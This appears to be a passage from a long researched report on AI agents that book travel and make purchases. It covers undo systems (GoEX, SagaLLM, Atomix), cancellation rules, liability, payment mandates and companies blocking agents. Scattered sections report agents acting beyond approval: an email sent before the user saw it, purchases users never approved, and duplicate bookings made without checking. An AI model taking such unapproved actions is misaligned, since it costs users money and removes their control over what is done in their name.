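GoEX is a program that carries out a language model's actions and tries to keep each one reversible. With files and databases, it can save the earlier version and restore it. With an outside service it usually can't, so it looks for a second request that undoes the first, such as deleting a Slack message after sending it. Developers can supply these undo requests, or the model can suggest them. GoEX records whether a suggested reversal worked so that the model is wrong about it at most once, though even one failed reversal may be expensive if the agent has booked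 a non-refundable hotel room.

GoEX can also test a reversal on a copy of the files or a simplified copy of the database. An agent has no copy of a hotel's booking system to test on, so Patil and colleagues suggest that services offer "dry runs", which show what a request would do without carrying it out. Booking.com's price preview is close to a dry run.

To undo an action, an agent needs the right details as well as the right command. Patil and colleagues point out that "delete" alone isn't enough to reverse "send" in Slack, since a delete request might also specify how many messages to remove. An agent that sends one wrong message and then deletes three has also removed messages it should have kept.

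To limit damage, GoEX gives the model access only to the services that the user's request mentions. For example, an agent asked to send a Slack message doesn't get the user's bank password. Shane Mac, whose bank balances ended up in his company's Slack, wanted a similar separation between his two agents.

Neither protection helps much in the paper's main example, in which an assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The assistant needs access to email to do the task, and nobody can recall an email after the first moments. The user could limit the assistant to reading email, but then it couldn't send the message. The paper describes a design and reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how often the suggested reversals work.

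### Cancelling a trip in reverse order

Undoing bookings becomes harder when several depend on each other. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses the saga, a method from 1987 database research that pairs every step with a compensating action to offset it. For a hotel booking, the compensating action is cancellation. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

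Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne. The system books the flight out, the Berlin hotel, the train, the Cologne hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel turns out to be full, this happens:

book flight → book Berlin hotel → book train → Cologne hotel fails → cancel train → cancel Berlin hotel → cancel flight

SagaLLM stores confirmation numbers, prices and cancellation deadlines outside the model's prompt. This matters in a long task, because a model that has lost the confirmation number for a train booking can't reliably cancel it.

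Cancelling everything isn't always the best response, though. If the train ticket has a $60 cancellation fee and another hotel in Cologne costs $30 more than the first, switching hotels is cheaper than cancelling the trip. Chang and Geng let the system replan only the affected part, but their workflow puts this step after the cancellations, when the fees may already be due.

Their experiments used four planning problems about a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, two of them with a sudden disruption such as a delayed flight, and involved no real bookings. In one problem, Claude 3.7 planned for the host to go out while the turkey was in the oven, although the instructions required someone to stay at home. The researchers report that SagaLLM avoids such mistakes, but they give no success rates. The results show that 2025 models lost track of constraints, but provide little evidence about how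 well automatic cancellation works.

### Holding back the email

Because a saga can cancel a hotel booking but can't unsend a message, *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) delays irreversible actions. In the paper's example, an agent reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. It holds the email and notifies the agent that it is queued. Atomix sends the email if every reservation succeeds. If the flight fails, it cancels the other reservations and discards the email.

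The researchers tested recovery on online shop tasks from τ-bench, with a 30% chance of a fault in each tool call. They counted a run as successful only if it finished the task without duplicates or leftover changes. Atomix succeeded in 17 of 30 runs, while most alternatives, including one based on compensating actions alone, succeeded in at most two. Restarting from a saved checkpoint did about as well, with 16 successes.

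A second test separated those two methods. In 500 trials, something went wrong and the email should never have gone out.

| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
| --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restart from a checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email in the wrong category | 300 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything. Like Atomix, two older methods sent no emails by mistake, but they needed more programming for each tool.

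The last row shows how much depends on a developer labelling each action correctly. Atomix also doesn't check whether a message makes sense, so if the bookings succeed, it will send an email addressed to the wrong friend. If a task ends with two irreversible messages, the first may go out before the second fails. Mohammadi and colleagues say software outside the receiving services can't prevent this.

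Few agents have anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remembering between tasks, found that reversing earlier decisions was the rarest of the abilities it looked for. Reversing outside effects, such as payments, was even rarer.

### From a draft to someone else's place

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were: there is a full record of the earlier state, the person or agent can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A draft email usually meets all three. A hotel booking fails the third because the hotel has received it and may have turned another guest away, so a cancellation offsets the booking without erasing it.

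Common bookings and messages differ in how much a correction leaves behind:

| Action | Correction | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Draft message | Delete it | Nothing |
| Free hold on a flight | Let it expire | Nothing for the traveller |
| Refundable room | Cancel before the deadline | The time spent cancelling |
| Table with a no-show fee | Cancel before the deadline | The fee, if the user is too late |
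| Non-refundable fare | Ask for an exception or a credit | Often most or all of the price |
| Sent message | Send a correction | The recipient's knowledge of the first message |
| Place taken from someone else | Ask the organiser to restore it | A missed class, or someone else in the place |

The same action can move down this table as time passes. A refundable room, for example, becomes non-refundable at the deadline. A single label for "book a hotel" is also too broad, because the details of the booking matter. Waghmare and Sufi's system can rate the same tool differently depending on what the agent enters in its fields.

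Careful people disagree about the labels. The researchers' draft list covers 536 tools, of which 203 change something, and it marks 115 of those 203 as irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools with help from an AI, his ratings matched the list for only 75 and were more severe for 67. Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules, such as whether to count a notification that an action happens to trigger. The disagreement matters in practice because Atomix leaks emails when a label is wrong.

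Grading also didn't reduce the number of approval requests in Waghmare and Sufi's data. They applied their rules, which also guard against data leaks, to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs. The rules would have led to 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for asking before every write. Reducing requests requires making more actions reversible, which for bookings depends mostly on the seller's terms.

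### Cancellation rules for flights, hotels and restaurants

US law gives air travellers who book a week or more before departure at least 24 hours to correct a mistake. Airlines must either hold the reservation at the quoted fare without payment or allow cancellation without penalty for that period (eCFR's *Customer Service Plan*).

American Airlines used to give 24-hour refunds on tickets bought at least two days before departure, but since July 2026 it has given them only where the law requires, on tickets bought at least seven days ahead. Seven days means exactly 168 hours, according to View from the Wing's *American Airlines Quietly Ends 24-Hour Refunds On Last-Minute Tickets* (2026), so an agent that books at 3 p.m. on Friday for a flight at noon the following Friday misses the cutoff by three hours. Someone who cancels a later booking now gets a travel credit, minus a fee for the cheapest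 tickets. An agent relying on the old policy would wrongly treat a ticket bought between two and seven days ahead as refundable.

The rule covers only tickets bought directly from an airline. Thrifty Traveler notes that only some online travel agencies follow it voluntarily. If an AI agent books through an online agency to save $10, its user may therefore lose the right to cancel a mistaken $400 booking.

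The EU's Consumer Rights Directive, available on EUR-Lex (2022), gives consumers 14 days to withdraw from most online purchases, but it excludes holiday accommodation, car hire, catering and leisure services booked for a specific date. A user can normally send back the wrong shoes ordered by an agent and pay only for the return, but must rely on the hotel's own terms to undo a wrong hotel booking.

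Hotels often sell the same room at a flexible rate, with free cancellation until a day or more before arrival, and at a lower, nonrefundable rate. Many restaurants let people cancel a reservation for free, while others take a deposit or charge for late cancellations and no-shows. An agent should read the cancellation terms before each booking and save the exact deadline, including the time zone.

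### Finding the mistake in time

A cancellation window helps only if someone notices the error in time. Elliott reports in *Surprise! She booked the wrong date for her husband’s flight* that Patricia Alexander used a travel agency to book flights from Minneapolis to Las Vegas for her husband and son. Five days later, she looked at Delta's website and found that the return flight was wrong, with $996 at stake. The agency had human staff, but a user who waited five days to check an AI agent's booking would be in the same position.

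A user may notice a wrong town in the confirmation email, but has little reason to look for anything to cancel when the agent has booked twice or wrongly reported that a booking failed. Undo is therefore least effective against the errors that approval also misses, unless the agent or its user checks the actual reservations.

### When the cancellation goes wrong

If an agent books the right flight home but the wrong flight out, the traveller might buy a new outbound flight and leave the wrong one unused. On Finnair, the traveller would then lose the flight home too, because the airline cancels all remaining flights on a ticket when a passenger doesn't use one (Finnair's *Can a return ticket be used for a one-way journey?*). Finnair instead tells passengers whose tickets allow changes to contact customer service, which will recalculate the fare.

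Such rules are very common on long-haul airlines, according to Which?'s *How missing a flight can cost you thousands*. IATA, the airlines' trade association, defends them in *Coupon Sequence and Use* as a way to keep fares low and reduce wasted seats. Even airline staff can get them wrong. Elliott reports in *American Airlines canceled my return flight because I missed a leg* that an American Airlines employee gave Christopher Prucha incorrect information about skipping a flight. The error cost him $969, which he got back after proving it with a paper boarding pass.

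Asking the airline to remove one flight is safer than skipping that flight, but Delta's assistant cancelled Colleen McCarthy's whole trip after such a request. An agent should therefore get the user's approval for the new fare before making the request and check the reservation afterwards.

An airline may cancel duplicate flight bookings before anyone corrects the mistake. A version of United's contract quoted in the forum thread *Duplicated / double / impossible* lets the airline cancel, without notice, reservations for the same passenger between the same or nearby cities on about the same date. American may cancel one or both of two conflicting reservations, according to Johnny Jet's *You Can’t Make "Duplicate" Reservations on American Airlines*.

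These automatic checks can remove a flight the passenger wanted. In *BA's (AI bot?) cancelling 'duplicate' bookings*, an anonymous traveller describes losing the return half of a trip after also booking a later flight on the same route that day. The traveller blames an AI system, but this is a guess.

An agent that finds two bookings and cancels one could leave its user with none if the airline has just cancelled the other. The same can happen if the user and the agent both notice the duplicate and cancel different bookings. To reduce the risk, the agent should look up both reservations immediately before cancelling one, cancel it by reservation number, and then check that the other is still valid.

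### Asking compared with undoing

Whether an agent should ask first or undo later depends on what an error costs. As an invented example, if an agent gets 5% of bookings wrong and cancelling a refundable booking takes $5 worth of the user's time, undoing errors costs an average of 25 cents per booking. If each approval request takes 50 cents' worth of attention, asking first costs twice as much.

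If the agent books refundable rooms without asking, errors cost an average of 5% × $5, or 25 cents a booking. That is less than the 50 cents it would cost to ask. With non-refundable $400 rooms, errors cost 5% × $400, or $20 a booking, so asking is far cheaper. More generally, asking is worthwhile if:

error rate × share of errors the user catches × average loss per error > cost of asking

If the user catches every error when asked, asking is worthwhile whenever an error would cost more than $10 on average. If the error rate fell to 0.5%, the threshold would rise to $100. More accurate agents should therefore ask less often about cheap bookings but still ask about a non-refundable $400 room.

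The experiments on approval show that users don't catch every error. They won't notice every wrong refundable booking in time either, and each one they miss costs the full $400. The table shows the average cost per booking under different assumptions. Users who miss an error in the approval request are assumed to be as likely to notice it later as if the agent hadn't asked for approval.

| Type of booking | Don't ask | Ask; user catches every error | Ask; user catches half |
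| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refundable, all errors noticed in time | $0.25 | $0.50 | $0.63 |
| Refundable, 90% noticed in time | $2.23 | $0.50 | $1.61 |
| Non-refundable | $20.00 | $0.50 | $10.50 |

In the middle row, missing one wrong booking in ten makes the "free" undo about nine times as expensive. Compared with asking a user who catches every error, acting first is cheaper only if the user notices about 99% of the errors before the deadline. That condition is hard to meet for a $400 room but much easier for a $15 purchase.

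The 25 cents also excludes the attention needed to find errors. If checking each booking afterwards costs the user 50 cents, the total is 75 cents, which is more than asking first would cost. But if the user can check a list of four bookings for the same 50 cents, checking costs about 13 cents a booking and the total falls to 38 cents, which is less than asking first would cost.

An agent therefore has the most reason to act before asking when a booking is cheap or refundable and the user will review it in time anyway. When a booking is expensive and non-refundable, asking for approval first is worthwhile even if the user is inattentive. If users caught only 13.6% of wrong bookings, the same as the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, asking would still cut the average cost from $20 to about $17.80.

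### Keeping mistakes cheap

An agent should prefer a refundable rate when the difference in price is small. In the table, a refundable room saves about $9 a booking for a user who catches half the errors when asked and notices 90% of the rest in time. If agent errors are the only concern, it makes sense to pay $5 extra for that room but not $40, though the traveller's plans might also change for other reasons. For US flights, the agent can often get a free correction period by booking directly with the airline at least a week before departure.

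Where an airline offers a free hold, it is even better than a refundable booking, because the airline cancels the reservation unless someone pays. An error that nobody notices is then cancelled too, whereas in a refundable booking it becomes permanent when the deadline passes. The user also gets up to a day to answer the agent's question, much as a short postponement gave the office assistant Friday more time. But if the user forgets to reply, a correct reservation is also cancelled, and the fare may then be higher. The agent should send a reminder before the hold expires, and it should never pay just because time is running out.

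For refundable bookings made without approval, the agent can send one daily list. Each entry should give the place, date, price and cancellation deadline. The agent should compile the list from the sellers' records so that any duplicates appear.

A daily list can arrive too late for a 24-hour cancellation window. If the list goes out at 8 p.m., a flight booked at 8:05 p.m. on Monday first appears on Tuesday with five minutes left to cancel. The agent should report such bookings immediately, or at least when the next list would leave too little time to act.

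Messages have no refundable option, as some bookings do, but the agent can delay sending them. During a ten-minute delay, the user can change the recipient or cancel the message without anyone else knowing. This works only if the user gets a notification showing the full text and the recipient. Such a delay could have helped Katie Jacobs Stanton, whose agent sent an email before she had seen it. Ten minutes would be too long for "I'm running five minutes late", and the delay offers little protection to someone who is asleep or in a meeting, so a sensitive message should wait for approval, however long that takes.

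The agent should also check that a delayed message is still correct before sending it. Before inviting friends to dinner, for example, it should confirm that the restaurant still has the table. If the table is gone, the agent can discard the invitation without having to send a correction. Atomix similarly holds a confirmation email until the bookings are complete.

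## Late 2026: Who pays for an agent's mistake, and who refuses agents

If nobody cancels a wrong booking in time, someone has to pay for it. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for one non-refundable room at $400. The hotel makes the booking but its reply gets lost, so the agent books again, and the traveller's card shows two charges of $400.

The law firm post Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* points out that several companies may stand behind one chat window, each with a plausible reason to blame another. For the second room, their positions might look like this:

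| Party | Reason not to pay | Weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traveller | Asked for one room | Chose the agent and gave it a way to pay |
| Agent's maker | The hotel's reply went missing, and the user accepted that the agent makes mistakes | Its agent booked again without checking |
| Booking platform | Passed on two valid orders | Could have checked for the same guest and dates |
| Hotel | Held two rooms that it could have sold to others | May have lost the reply, and may resell the room |
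| Card issuer | The cardholder let the agent pay | The cardholder wanted only one payment |

The traveller has already paid, so they bear the loss unless another party agrees to return the money or a court orders a refund. The hotel can usually settle the matter fastest, as Marriott's staff did when they cancelled Muse's second reservation, but it may have no duty to do so.

### When the assistant belongs to the airline or hotel

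The law is clearest when a company's own assistant makes the mistake. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a Canadian small-claims tribunal decided in February 2024, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused his claim because its actual policy didn't allow claims after booking, according to TechHQ's *Oh, Air Canada! Airline pays out after AI accident*.

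Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and that Moffatt should have followed a link in the chatbot's answer to the correct policy. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, rejected both arguments. He found that customers had no reason to think one part of the airline's website was less accurate than another, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt got back C$650.88 of his C$1,640.36 fare, plus interest and fees.

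A small-claims decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but the same reasoning would fit a case like Colleen McCarthy's, in which Delta's own assistant told her that her flight home was still booked. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Without it, he would have needed another way to prove what the chatbot told him.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, likewise says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for its AI agent just as it is for an employee, even if another company designed the agent. A business that breaks consumer protection law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission said in 2024 that existing laws contain no exemption for AI, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes.

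These rules help less in the example of the two rooms, because the hotel didn't tell the traveller anything false and the agent that booked twice wasn't the hotel's.

### When the agent belongs to the traveller

In most of the US, the hotel can argue that the traveller is bound by both bookings. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. Its definition of such a system, an "electronic agent", is broad enough to cover a language model that books rooms, though the drafters had much simpler programs in mind.

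Stripe, which runs Muse's payment wallet, Link, removes some of the doubt by contract. Under its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), users who connect an agent to Link accept that it is an electronic agent in this sense and that its transactions legally bind them. The contract is between Stripe and the user, so it doesn't settle every dispute with a hotel, but it weakens a user's defence that the agent was to blame.

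The Act also lets a person escape some mistakes made with another party's automated system. All of these conditions have to hold:

1. The person made an error in dealing with the system.
2. The system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error.
3. On learning of the error, the person promptly told the other party and explained that they hadn't meant to be bound.
4. The person took reasonable steps to return whatever they had received, and had not benefited from it.

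This protects someone who types 11 rooms instead of one on a website that takes the order immediately. It fits an agent's mistake less well, because the traveller made no typing error and a court would have to decide whether the agent's error counts as the traveller's. Most booking sites also show a final page where the buyer can correct the details, so a wrong date or town booked there does not meet the second condition.

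A duplicate is a harder case because the final page for the second room would show the right hotel, dates and price, leaving nothing to correct. The traveller could argue that only a warning about the existing booking would have given them a real chance to prevent the error. The hotel could answer that the agent could have looked up the reservation first. A traveller who hopes to use this rule should write to the hotel as soon as they discover the second booking, because waiting would undermine the third condition.

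### What the agent's maker promises

Meta has accepted more responsibility for Muse in Britain than in the US. Politico compared the two sets of terms, and the Arabic news site El Balad summarises its findings. In the US, Meta limits its liability to $250, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud. It also excludes liability for losses from the agent's unintended, mistaken or unauthorised actions as far as the law allows. The British terms set no maximum on Meta's liability.

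If the second room costs $400, an American user who recovers the full $250 would still be $150 short, and the exclusion might leave them with nothing. A British user could claim the full cost but would have to show that Meta was at fault.

The CMA made Meta promise "reasonable skill and care" in its British terms, according to Media Drum World's *Meta’s Muse AI shopper* (2026). UK law already includes this standard in consumer contracts for services, but no court has yet applied it to an AI agent's mistake. Meta's terms also warn that Muse may not complete actions as intended. A user whose agent booked again without checking could point out that the strongest models in Li's experiments almost always checked first. Meta would have a better defence if the first booking was a late commit, which checking can't reliably catch.

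Users might be better protected if Britain changes its product liability law. El Balad reports that the Law Commission, which reviews legislation, has proposed counting software as a product. Companies could then be liable for some kinds of harm without the injured person having to prove carelessness.

Link's terms give the traveller little help with a duplicate room. The hotel, as the seller, is responsible for refunds, and its cancellation policy applies. Stripe generally limits its liability to $200 or the price of the order, whichever is greater. For a $400 room the limit would be $400, but the traveller would need a valid claim against Stripe to recover anything from it.

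Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) also advertises free cover for damaged or lost items, price drops and returns on eligible Muse purchases made through Link. These benefits suit unwanted goods better than unwanted hotel bookings. Stripe's *Link Purchase Protections* (2026) describes the wider programme as covering physical goods and digital subscriptions, for US residents only. Muse has its own coverage terms within that programme. Paying through Link doesn't guarantee that a purchase is eligible, and Stripe can change or end the programme at any time.

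Morgan Lewis recommends that contracts define which errors qualify for a remedy, how the parties verify them, how soon the customer must report them and what the customer gets. Refunding the second room would usually be enough for a duplicate booking, but a traveller booked into the wrong town may also need a last-minute replacement at three times the price, which a refund of the original room wouldn't cover. The firm also expects providers to resist claims from travellers who approved an accurate confirmation without reading it.

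### Asking the bank for the money back

A card issuer has to decide whether the cardholder authorised the payment. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a payment doesn't count as unauthorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Someone who connects a card to an agent has given it at least some authority. ConductAtlas, a blog that analyses companies' terms, asked in June 2026 whether linking a card authorises a purchase the user never saw, and found no platform whose terms specifically addressed such questions. Stripe's October terms now make an agent's transactions binding on the user.

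Jeremy Barnum, JPMorgan Chase's chief financial officer, warned in October that customers who hand over their login details could be responsible if an agent does something they didn't want, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

If a hotel charges a card twice for one reservation, the billing error is obvious to the bank. But if an agent books two rooms by mistake, the hotel has two reservation numbers and can show that it held both rooms. The traveller needs evidence that both reservations came from one request, such as the agent's log with the time of each call. Saving the agent's list of completed actions before contacting the bank could help a Muse user show this.

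In Britain, Section 75 makes a credit card company jointly responsible with the seller for purchases costing between £100 and £30,000. Media Drum World reports that, according to the consumer group Which?, it isn't yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback, the card networks' refund process, covers purchases through an AI platform. Even if Section 75 applies, the customer needs a claim against the seller for breach of contract or misrepresentation. If an agent books two hotel rooms instead of one and the hotel keeps both ready, the customer has no such claim against the hotel.

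### Signed records of what the user approved

Payment companies are trying to reduce such disputes by recording the user's permission in a form that others can verify. Google published one design, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. It uses digitally signed records called mandates. If the user is present, the shop signs a cart listing the exact items and price, and the user signs it to approve the purchase. If the user will be away, they sign instructions in advance, which can include a price limit and a deadline. The card network and the bank receive another record showing that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

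Mastercard's Agent Pay and Visa's Intelligent Commerce, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a token that an approved agent can use within limits set by the user. In Stripe's Link wallet, the user grants the agent access and the agent then submits a "spend request", according to The Paypers' *Stripe launches Link wallet for autonomous AI agent payments*. Link can also give the agent a single-use card number, which hides the real number from the shop.

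In a British trial in November 2026, an agent ordered nine small pizzas from Papa John's without using a card. It ordered them under a mandate agreed with Lloyds Bank that set a maximum for each payment and each month. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, hosted the test. TrueLayer, the payment firm involved, said existing buyer protection would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product, Media Drum World reports.

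A spending limit doesn't prevent duplicate bookings. If a traveller allows £300 per payment and £1,000 per month, an agent can book a £250 room twice and stay within both limits. The record would suggest the traveller had authorised £500.

| Mistake | What a signed record would show | Would it prevent the mistake? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two rooms after one approval of an exact cart | One approval and two payments | Only if each approval can pay once |
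| Two rooms under a general spending limit | Two payments within the limit | No |
| A room in Naples, Florida, instead of Italy | The user approved the Florida hotel | Only if the user notices the address |
| Two rooms payable on arrival | Nothing, since no payment has taken place | No |
| A purchase with store credit | Nothing, if the payment bypasses the scheme | No |

A signed cart is strong evidence in the first case because it would show that the traveller agreed to one room. The agent's maker could not plausibly claim approval for the second. In the Naples case, the same evidence would count against the traveller. However, the signature proves only that someone with the user's device approved certain details, not that they read or understood them.

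To prevent a duplicate payment, the payment system has to accept each approval only once, much as a hotel's system does with an idempotency key. This fails if the agent asks for a new approval after an apparent failure and the user grants it. Even if the system blocks the second payment, the hotel may still hold a second reservation and charge a no-show fee later.

### British regulators and Muse

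British regulators discussed Muse's terms with Meta before the agent launched in Britain on 24 November 2026. Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, said the talks had made the terms fairer and that the CMA would now examine how Muse works in practice, according to LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta’s AI assistant*. The Information Commissioner's Office, the privacy regulator, got Meta to agree voluntarily to report on the product as it develops.

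Meta declined a suggestion to test Muse with the FCA first, according to Colin Payne, the regulator's head of innovation. He said such a test usually takes weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before. Meta said it had engaged constructively with regulators.

A week before the launch, a group of four British regulators told ministers they expected companies to check both the first version of an agent and each significant change to it against the law. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) explains why this matters to a company that works with an agent's maker. A retailer may let the agent check an order's status but want to decide separately whether it can start returns or request refunds. If the maker can add those abilities in an ordinary update, the retailer may become involved in mistakes it never agreed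 to risk.

### United's ban

On 11 November 2026 United Airlines announced that it would stop outside AI agents from booking its flights. Its reasons included unintended purchases, unwanted account changes and unwanted use of frequent-flyer miles, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*. It also objected to customers sharing their login details. The airline added that passengers must declare at check-in that their bags contain no banned substances, and that an agent making this declaration for them could break federal rules.

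United's ban on unauthorized AI bookings covers its website and app as well as travel agencies and comparison sites. Travellers can still use AI to find a fare, but a person has to complete the booking. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that United changed its contract with passengers so that it can cancel an agent's booking without notice. It promised to honour bookings agents made before 11 November. United may approve particular agents in future, but had no agreements with any when it announced the ban.

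Under the new rule, the airline could cancel a user's booking even if the agent booked the right flight on the right day at the right price. The rule also doesn't settle who pays for an unintended purchase. According to Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks*, United planned to direct customers to help if an agent did something they hadn't intended, but that doesn't guarantee a refund.

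### Other refusals and agreements

Several other companies restrict agents. Yelp, which lists restaurants and other local businesses, admits only agents whose makers pay for its data, according to Infobae's *Los agentes de IA prometían hacer compras y reservas* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab block agents from customers' accounts for security reasons. The restaurant booking service Resy says it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents, according to Axios.

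Delta's position is less clear. Infobae reports that the airline prevents agents from booking, but Delta told TechCrunch only that it had no integration for them. Engadget notes that Delta didn't confirm deliberately blocking any. The distinction matters to someone whose agent books through Delta's website anyway, because the lack of an integration doesn't mean that Delta bans agents.

Amazon blocked Muse within two weeks of its US launch. Amazon said that Meta had not told it about the agent, that Muse didn't identify itself, and that it seemed to store customers' login details, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026). Meta said in its launch announcement that login details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them.

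Other retailers, including Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, agreed to let Muse buy from their sites. Digiday's *Shopify has quietly set boundaries for ‘buy-for-me’ AI bots on merchant sites* reported that Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, had told developers in July 2025 that agents could not complete a payment without a final review step. By September 2026, Shopify was working with Meta to let Muse check out at all its shops. In Britain, easyJet and Trainline signed deals with Meta, so travel companies are divided too.

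An agreement doesn't guarantee that the agent can finish a purchase. Walmart's tests to check that visitors are human have interrupted Muse, although Walmart says it didn't mean to stop the agent. A test that appeared just after the agent had submitted an order could also increase the risk of a duplicate, because the agent might be unable to check whether the order had gone through.

### Safety or commercial interest

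Meta responded to the blocks by arguing that a company that refuses a personal agent also refuses the customer behind it. Perplexity, an AI company that Amazon sued over Perplexity's shopping agent, went further and accused Amazon of not believing in people's right to have an assistant or employee act for them, according to VirasoroVirtual's *Los sitios web empiezan a cerrarle la puerta a los agentes* (2026). A judge ordered Perplexity to stop the agent's purchases, but an appeals court reversed the order in August 2026. Amazon then filed an amended complaint, and the case continues.

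Gruber (2026), in *Amazon Blocks Meta's Muse AI Assistant*, sees merit on both sides. He argues that Amazon wouldn't, and seemingly couldn't, stop him from hiring a person to shop there for him. But he also considers it ordinary for a business to block unauthorised software, and he suspects that Meta does the same on Instagram and Facebook. The comparison with a human assistant also has limits, because a shop that can't recognise a faulty agent can't tell which customers' orders to check.

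Commercial interest clearly plays a part at United. The day before the ban, its chief executive, Scott Kirby, said, "I don't want to create another middleman," according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said airlines were partly worried that AI companies would eventually want payment for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents From Booking*. Flight searches also cost airlines money, and agents can make a great many of them.

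Perplexity says Amazon wants people rather than agents on its site because people look at advertisements. Amazon has an agent, Buy for Me, that purchases products from other brands' websites, so it doesn't object in principle to agents making purchases. Since September, the internet company Cloudflare's default setting for new websites has blocked agents only on pages that carry advertisements.

The security concerns are also real. A stored password can give an agent far more access than one booking requires, and users have reported purchases they never approved. But a company worried only about these problems could accept agents that identify themselves, never receive the customer's password and get approval for each purchase. Southwest has taken a step in this direction by letting ChatGPT users see its flights and continue to its website. United's safety argument will look stronger if it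 later admits agents that meet such conditions than if it admits only those whose makers pay.

A draft US bill would limit the largest companies' freedom to refuse agents. The *AI AGENT Act* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), published in June, proposes that large online platforms give access to agents authorised by a user. The Federal Trade Commission could set terms and approve independent certifiers. A platform with its own consumer agent might have to give outside agents equivalent access. A certifier could, for example, require an agent to reuse its idempotency key after a timeout, which would protect hotels and airlines as well as travellers from duplicate bookings.
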